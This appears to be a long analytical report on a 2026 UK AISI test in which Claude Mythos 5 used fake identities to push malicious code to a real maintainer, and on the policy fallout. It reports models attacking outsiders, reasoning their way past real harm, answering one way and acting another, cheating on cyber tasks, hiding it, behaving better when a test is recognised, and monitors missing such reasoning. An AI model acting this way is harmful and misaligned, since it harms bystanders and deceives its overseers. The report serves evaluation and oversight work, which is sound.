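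With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. This small sample suggests a true rate of at least 86 per cent, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 2.5 per cent chance of continuing 25 times in a row. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of the 25 attacks may not have reached the maintainer.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the same summary, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 attempts (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 31). This supports UK AISI's admission that the lack of such an instruction contributed to the incident, but it also shows that an instruction is not enough to protect strangers on the internet.

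The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked as often as before, so a tester who relied only on its answers would have misjudged its behaviour.

Five other models, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in the others. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack.

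### Bad arguments for carrying on

When asked whether the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for doubting it. The researchers listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid. About 90 per cent of its answers cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year was 2026. Another argument was circular: a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

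All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models whose reasoning lets them finish their tasks. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers concede that their evidence for the role of training is indirect, because they don't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

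Opus 5, one of the models under test, also classified all the models' outputs, so its mistakes could have affected any of these figures. Only serious errors would overturn a result of 25 out of 25, but smaller differences between models are less reliable.

Motivated reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. Developers often use a second AI model to read an agent's reasoning and flag signs of wrongdoing. If the reasoning describes an attack as a legitimate part of an exercise, this monitor may not flag the attack. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

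### Comparing eight models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a cyber challenge and could try attacking an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
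| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst, but the models with low scores held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5's recorded reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol did. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of space for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

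Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also raised the possibility of being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have held back because they were better behaved, because they recognised the test, or both.

### Where the institute and Anthropic agree

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports, as the institute does, that the incident involved nine of 43 runs, with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. It adds that such access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

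At first, Anthropic's public comments drew attention to the testing. In August it told reporters that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasted the British test with incidents in the company's own evaluations, where a contractor's misconfiguration had accidentally connected models to the internet.

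By October the company was also criticising its model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI wrote that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Each organisation accepted a fault on its own side, which makes their accounts more credible than if they had blamed each other.

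XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer models did better because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. The institute's researchers say they can't tell from their data. Better training would mean that the danger is shrinking, while better recognition would mean that the tests are becoming less informative.

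UK AISI was responsible for the attack reaching real people, since a closed network would have contained even a badly behaved model. Mistakes in its task prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules in some runs. Anthropic is responsible for the model's tendency to invent identities to deceive people. A faulty prompt is a poor excuse for that, and agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

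Anthropic's own incidents support this division. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a contractor had built. The models had been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so their confusion was more understandable than Mythos 5's in the British test. In both settings, outsiders were exposed because the models had a real internet connection.

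### A realistic test can cause harm

Choices that make a test more realistic, such as removing safeguards and adding tools, also make it more dangerous, and the danger grows with the model's ability. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough. It had good reason to reconsider by April, when its own tests showed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network.

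Simulating the internet, as the researchers did in their replay, is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to do convincingly. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results from its tools as fabricated. Its 32 per cent rate of attempted attacks might have been lower if it had treated the targets as real, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the replay. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

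A closed network running real software would be a useful compromise for many tests, since an agent could attack the software without reaching anyone outside. It would be less useful for studying how agents treat strangers, which requires either a good simulation or people who have agreed to take part.

### Test awareness and cheating

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It may attack more freely if it treats the victims as imaginary, or hold back if it suspects that somebody is checking its behaviour. The second possibility is more dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is. If a model recognises a share *s* of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate *m* in the rest, testers will observe a rate of

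(1 − *s*) × *m*

Suppose one model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 20 per cent of the rest. Testers will see it misbehave in 2 per cent of all runs. A second model that never recognises a test and misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs will look worse, although it would misbehave only a quarter as often as the first in real work that neither model suspected was a test.

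Nobody has measured this effect well enough to correct for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, a later model. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

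Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation, because models sometimes reason this way during real use too. They report that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its real internal traffic. At that rate, a million tasks would include 7,600 cases in which a model might treat real consequences as imaginary.

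Cheating also threatens the validity of tests. A model cheats when it gets the required answer by a route that the testers meant to rule out, such as looking up a published solution. A week before the July incident came to light, UK AISI reported that five leading models had all cheated in cyber tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

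Suppose a model appears to solve 60 of 100 challenges, but the transcripts show that it cheated on 15 by looking up the answers. Its score could be between 45 and 60 per cent, because it might have solved some of those 15 without cheating. If a score of 50 per cent triggered a government review, officials' treatment of those 15 would determine whether it happened. Excluding them would understate the danger if a real attacker could look up the same answers, but including them would overstate the model's skill at problems nobody has solved before.

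Models don't reliably report their own cheating, so testers have to read transcripts of what they did. Because a single run can fill hundreds of pages, institutes increasingly use other AI models to search the transcripts. According to iTnews, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour after the July incident. Automated searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth.

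### Who may authorise such a test

Anthropic could allow UK AISI to run Mythos 5 without its usual filters, and UK AISI could authorise attacks on its own simulated networks, but neither could consent on behalf of the maintainer. Companies that hire people to break into computer systems normally get the owner's permission first, and researchers who experiment on people normally get their consent. UK AISI had not planned to attack anyone, so the question is whether it was entitled to take the risk without asking those who would bear it.

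A testing team is badly placed to answer that question on its own, because more realistic tests give it more informative results while people outside the test bear much of the added risk. UK AISI has now decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, instead of granting it by default. The rule would protect them better if someone who didn't need the results had to approve the justification. Developers could also make such approval a condition of lending a model without its safeguards, since they know what the model can do and their reputation suffers if the test goes wrong.

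UK AISI is also adding controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) goes further, saying a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This is the right standard for a testing body, because meeting it would have prevented the attack without anyone having to predict what Mythos 5 would do.

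### Who must tell the people affected

UK AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, about the incident before making it public. UK AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties and published its report a week after the alert. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

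Both did this without waiting to settle whose duty it was, but a maintainer shouldn't have to depend on their willingness to do so. The disclosures have raised questions about liability and disclosure standards across the industry, according to The Record. The EU's Code of Practice requires incident reports to the AI Office, not to victims, and does not govern tests by a British government body. Britain's plans for a cyber security bill concern how the authorities should learn of AI incidents, which would not by itself ensure that victims are told.

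The body that ran the test should have the first duty to inform the people affected. It has the logs and can identify them fastest, while the AI developer may have seen nothing. But it also has a reason to delay, because an early warning would reveal its mistake before it could explain it. A short deadline would counter that incentive. The project's maintainer needs to know quickly which accounts were false and which files are dangerous, but can wait longer for an explanation of the model's behavior.

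### Who reviews the reviewer

When a safety institute causes an incident, it ends up investigating itself. UK AISI has an incentive to emphasise the model's faults, while Anthropic has an incentive to emphasise flaws in the test. Having both investigate was a useful check, but they also depend on each other for access and cooperation. They shared transcripts under an agreement that let a few researchers on each side read the full text and a larger group read redacted versions.

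UK AISI has also asked METR, the non-profit that ran the trial of AI help on a machine-learning task, for an independent review, and is giving it the transcripts. Preparing for such a review can uncover mistakes. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts missing from its first search, which led it to its fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

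The transcripts should let METR judge whether UK AISI has described the incident fairly and whether its staff missed earlier warning signs. The transcripts are less likely to show whether Mythos 5 learned to explain away inconvenient evidence during Anthropic's training. Testing that would require details of the training and probably experiments on how changing it affects the model, and UK AISI had neither.

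## White House control over the US institute and over British access

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the company and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were still investigating the July incident, and the institute had not received the model to test. Later that month, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until the American government had tested them. By November, the White House had reportedly also brought the American institute, now called CAISSI, under closer control. Much of this comes from anonymous officials, so it is less certain than the test results the institutes publish.

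### A new name and a new job

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The complaint was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and its standards were voluntary.

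The new mandate made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and NIST still describes it that way. A single contact can save a developer from negotiating separately with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, which the centre is supposed to coordinate with. But the centre leads only unclassified evaluations. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision that matters most to developers, which is whether a model passes the secret cyber threshold.

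The second renaming, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, followed Trump's general order to call AI "Super Intelligence", so it is weaker evidence of what the administration wanted from the centre than the first renaming.

### Three heads in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Mitchell reported on 23 April that the department dropped him before he had formally joined, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the centre's director was hired and then fired within days. The department then picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

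The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic, where Burns had worked, was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns may have lost the job because of his former employer, but no named official has said so. An ordinary concern about conflicts of interest could also explain the decision, since he would have overseen tests of models made by two companies he had worked for.

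Fall resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios and said that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would also serve as the centre's acting director. An unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, the department had introduced him as the next director and mentioned no limit on his term. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

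None of this proves political interference, but it leaves the centre without a leader who has the time and standing to defend its findings. Raman also runs a much larger organisation and may hand over the centre at any time.

### One-eighth of the British budget

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. The centre's budget was the same in 2024, although it now has agreements with five developers instead of two.

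The sum is small. Having research centres run the secret cyber tests, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would alone cost three to seven and a half times as much in the first year. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the British institute has more capacity overall than the American one.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A developer that must undergo some kind of government testing has good reason to prefer a competent laboratory that it already has an agreement with.

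### Reporting to a White House office

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead mentioned a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The arrangement is plausible but has not been confirmed on the record.

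Critics fear that officials will alter or withhold the centre's findings to please an industry that Trump has largely trusted to regulate itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this field. No one has shown that a finding was altered, but alterations would be hard to detect because the centre appears to have stopped publishing its reviews of American models.

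Political pressure could also make a finding harsher. The administration favours some developers and opposes others, and in 2026 it called Anthropic a security risk. A White House office that sees results early could as easily want a severe report on a company it is fighting as a mild one on a company it likes. Developers who hand over unreleased models therefore have their own reasons to want the centre's scientists to determine the results.

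Some people argue, however, that working closely with Trump's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because a small team deep inside the Commerce Department may find a serious danger and struggle to reach anyone who can act on it. A warning that reaches the president's staff the same day could change a decision about a release. So far there is no sign of either benefit. The report that described the new arrangement also described a centre with $10 million and no permanent leader. The arrangement was still new in November, so the next federal budget will be better evidence.

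The centre was always close to politics. It belongs to a department led by a cabinet member, Lutnick, who in 2025 attached his own verdict on DeepSeek to the centre's measurements. The Associated Press compared the centre's work with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data and sets national safety standards. That agency also belongs to a department under a presidential appointee, but its findings are hard to tamper with, largely because carmakers and drivers can read them.

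This comparison suggests that the arrangement's informality is more worrying than its closeness to the White House. If CAISSI formally reported to a named office, Congress could ask that office which changes it had requested, but calls from the White House to staff may leave no record. Publishing results, or at least giving them unedited to a congressional committee, would reduce the risk of altered findings without making the centre less influential.

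### The export order of June 2026

The US government had already cut off foreigners' access to an American model. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It suspended both models for every customer because separating Americans from foreigners was too difficult. The order cited national security, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about a possible jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

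The order did not affect the tests that UK AISI had already run. Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations to have received Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late July, the institute was using Mythos 5 in the cyber tests that went wrong. But after June, any American developer knew that the government could turn a request into an order within days.

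RUSI also argues that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk is badly placed to refuse a "voluntary" arrangement. Its argument concerns the American government's own early access to models, but the same reasoning applies to a request to withhold a model from others.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that Anthropic was the first developer to withhold a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear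 that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

Anthropic gave no explanation at the time but hinted at one in its launch announcement, which said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to extend access, including to partners abroad. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

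OpenAI at first acted differently from Anthropic. The Cabinet Office pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, before its public release. Anthropic's decision therefore looked like it might be a one-off, and The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether it was.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, in the *Politico* article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. OpenAI's actions are less clear. Kelly wrote that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either, but he was relying on other reports, and neither company answered his questions.

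How much the institute lost depended on the model. Once a developer puts a model on general sale, British testers can use it like any other customer. However, they don't get the versions with safeguards removed, and their tests come too late to influence the launch. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so the institute could not test it without Anthropic's permission.

### The reasons given

*Politico* relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also has a role in the secret cyber tests. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg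 the next day.

This is a reasonable aim for a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software. Every extra organisation with a copy, or a version without safeguards, is another place someone might steal it from. A government might also want to repair its own networks before even a close ally can search for the same flaws. But this aim does not explain why the British had to wait for the whole American review to finish, when the two had tested models jointly in 2024 and again in the summer of 2026.

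The senior official also gave *Politico* a broader justification, saying that "they're American companies" and that the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with reports from the *Financial Times* and the Cabinet Office that UK AISI had received earlier Anthropic models before release and had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. It could still be true if American officials had finished with those models first, in which case nobody outside noticed the policy until it delayed a British test.

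No one quoted in these reports mentioned the July incident, although it would have been an obvious reason for caution about giving the institute access to powerful models without safeguards.

A rule that the Americans go first can leave the British too little time to test a model before launch, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that Northgate, the invented developer, finishes its model Heron 40 days before the planned launch, and that UK AISI needs 21 days to test it. If both governments start at once, the British finish with 19 days to spare. If the British must wait while the Americans use the full 30 days that the voluntary cyber procedure allows, they get 10 days, less than half of what they need. Northgate could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales, and no law requires the test.

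### The reported reversal

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would let American developers share models with UK AISI before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whereas the September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Butcher calls the original decision an order, while *Politico* and Reuters described it as a request, and nobody has published its text.

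Reuters could not get a comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's AI testing* (2026). The best independent evidence is the institute's own study of the July incident, published on 23 October, which included 300 runs with Mythos 5.1. The institute had therefore gained access to the model by then, though only after its launch.

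Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether early access has fully returned. When the minister was asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute their latest models before release, he replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This discretion probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also meant that the public learned from a newspaper that the institute had been left out.

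The table separates what people have confirmed on the record from what rests on press reports and unnamed sources.

| Event | Confirmed on the record | Unnamed sources or press reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Burns loses the post, April | The Commerce Department selected Fall | Whether Burns had already started; any reason beyond "a different direction" |
| Fall resigns, July | The Commerce Department; Raman is acting director | That the appointment was always temporary |
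| CAISSI staff report to a White House office | Nothing | Two former officials |
| UK AISI does not get Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic limited the model to American organisations; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access | British fears of protectionism |
| White House asks for new models to be held back, September | Nothing | One senior American official, one person familiar with the matter and one British official |
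| White House reverses the request, October | Nothing from the White House or the companies | *The Telegraph*'s report |

### Two permissions

In September 2026, UK AISI needed permission from both the developer and the developer's home government to get access to a model. For nearly three years, the institute and its critics had worried mainly about whether developers would agree. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a parliamentary committee was concerned about developers failing to provide the access they had promised. Government permission had attracted little attention because successive US administrations had encouraged joint testing.

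Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing government pressure from a company's own choice. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because officials asked it to, because it wanted to repair its relations with the administration, or for commercial reasons. It had no duty to explain its decision, even to the institute. Under a purely voluntary system, a foreign government can block a test with an informal request, and the company can present the decision as its own.

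Commentators disagreed about what was to blame for the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start" and dismissed any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than another two years. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might even see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern them from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blamed the voluntary system and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

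Britain recovered its access within weeks, which counts against the strongest version of McBride's prediction. But the reversal supports his diagnosis, because the decision was made in Washington and no British law or contract played any part in it. Access restored after lobbying can be withdrawn again after a quarrel, and the two governments already have grounds for one. Britain wants common international safety standards, while CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

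Britain has some influence of its own. The institute's tests have helped both companies fix their products, and it has more staff and a larger budget than its American counterpart. The minister told the Lords in June that the government is also investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. Domestic models might eventually make Britain less dependent, but they would not help the institute understand the American models that British hospitals, banks and criminals will use in the meantime.

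### The British institute moves closer to the prime minister

The British government has also brought its institute closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI, and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ministers still use the older name, Cabinet Office, in letters and speeches. Narayan, who oversees the institute, gained a seat at the cabinet table.

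On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote directly to Burnham about the growing risks. He read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also reported evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

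Scientists gave Burnham, the head of government, an unwelcome message, and he acted on it in public. Supporters of closer ties hope for the same benefit in Washington. Because the letter is public, readers can compare what the institute told Burnham with what he told Parliament. The Associated Press described no comparable record of what CAISSI's staff tell the White House.

The British arrangement also has weaknesses. UK AISI is part of the government it advises, and a prime minister can publish one letter and withhold the next. MPs have also found the institute hard to reach. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

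The Tony Blair Institute has recommended making UK AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It would not be a regulator, because it might lose developers' trust if it enforced rules. Distance from ministers would make its findings more credible, but an arm's-length body might struggle to get the prime minister to read out a letter within a day. The move in July instead brought UK AISI closer to ministers.

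### Statutory powers, promised and missing

Britain has given its AI safety institute no statutory powers. In its 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, the party told a parliamentary committee that it would shortly consult on such rules and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

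The government said its aim in putting the institute on a statutory footing was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. An act with that aim would make the institute harder to abolish, but would not by itself entitle it to access any models. South Korea's law gives its institute a similar footing and leaves investigations and orders to a ministry.

By 2026 ministers had become vaguer. In April Narayan told Parliament that the institute's role was to build an evidence base, and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, for example by the authorities that already oversee medicine or finance (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). On 4 September, after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan wrote to Byrne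 on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

In November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, alongside targeted laws and an international convention.

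Burnham's response on 30 November took up some of these ideas as principles, but not as law. He called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and told the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. However, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes him as asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. It also mentions another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't give the institute's share. The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the document describes it, the bill gives UK AISI no right to demand a model.

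Such a right would not have settled the dispute with Washington. A British law would probably cover only models that companies offer in Britain, and Anthropic had at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. If the United States formally banned an export that British law required, the developer would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market. Most developers would obey their home government and leave British customers without the product. The EU is in a similar position. Its cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1.

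A legal right of access would still make an informal request much less effective. A developer with a statutory duty to the institute could not quietly comply with a call from the White House, because it would have to explain itself to a British authority or face a penalty. To stop the test, American officials would need a formal order like the one in June, stating a legal basis that the company could challenge and legislators in both countries could read. They might well issue one for a model they considered dangerous, but probably not for every new release.

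## Outside auditors under the 2026 White House accord

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers. The same month, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to let private auditors check their safety controls. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the American safety institute, now called CAISSI, has no role in the accord.

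### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The administration was under pressure because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

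Each company committed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord at length. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

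| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
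| Committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, which the auditors will presumably check. An early start could be useful, but an auditor who helps a company write its standards will later judge their own work.

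The accord contains no penalties, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution". The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't require the company to publish their findings or send them to CAISSI, although it promises that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. Stan's list of the officials at the December meeting includes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, and the president's science adviser, but nobody from CAISSI or its parent body, NIST. With $10 million a year and an acting director, CAISSI would have struggled to audit six companies.

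CAISSI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it may examine some of the same models as the auditors. But the accord doesn't provide for CAISSI and the auditors to exchange results, so an auditor might approve a company's controls without knowing that government testers had already defeated them.

### Auditing procedures and testing models

An auditor of procedures checks whether a company's staff follow its rules, while a tester checks what a model or a safeguard does. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, has a monitor that raises an alert when its model Heron seems to be helping with a cyberattack. Staff must review every alert within a day. An auditor picks 60 of the last 3,000 alerts at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. If staff had been late with 5 per cent of alerts, the chance of finding no late reviews in a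 sample of 60 would be less than 5 per cent (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the auditor can be fairly confident that staff follow the rule.

However, the auditor has looked only at alerts, so it has learned nothing about attacks the monitor missed. A tester would stage 50 attacks and count how many triggered an alert. If only 20 did, Northgate's staff would be promptly reviewing alerts about two-fifths of the attacks but would not know about the rest. Testing only the monitor could also mislead, because a monitor that detects 48 out of 50 attacks is of little use if nobody reads its alerts.

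The accord allows either kind of check, since a company may choose an "auditor or evaluator". Either one must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If Northgate designed its monitor to catch amateurs, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended even if experts routinely evaded it. The December statement describes the external auditor's task more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". An auditor would need to test models to do that properly, but the White House has not said that companies must allow such testing.

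### Who picks, pays and accredits the auditor

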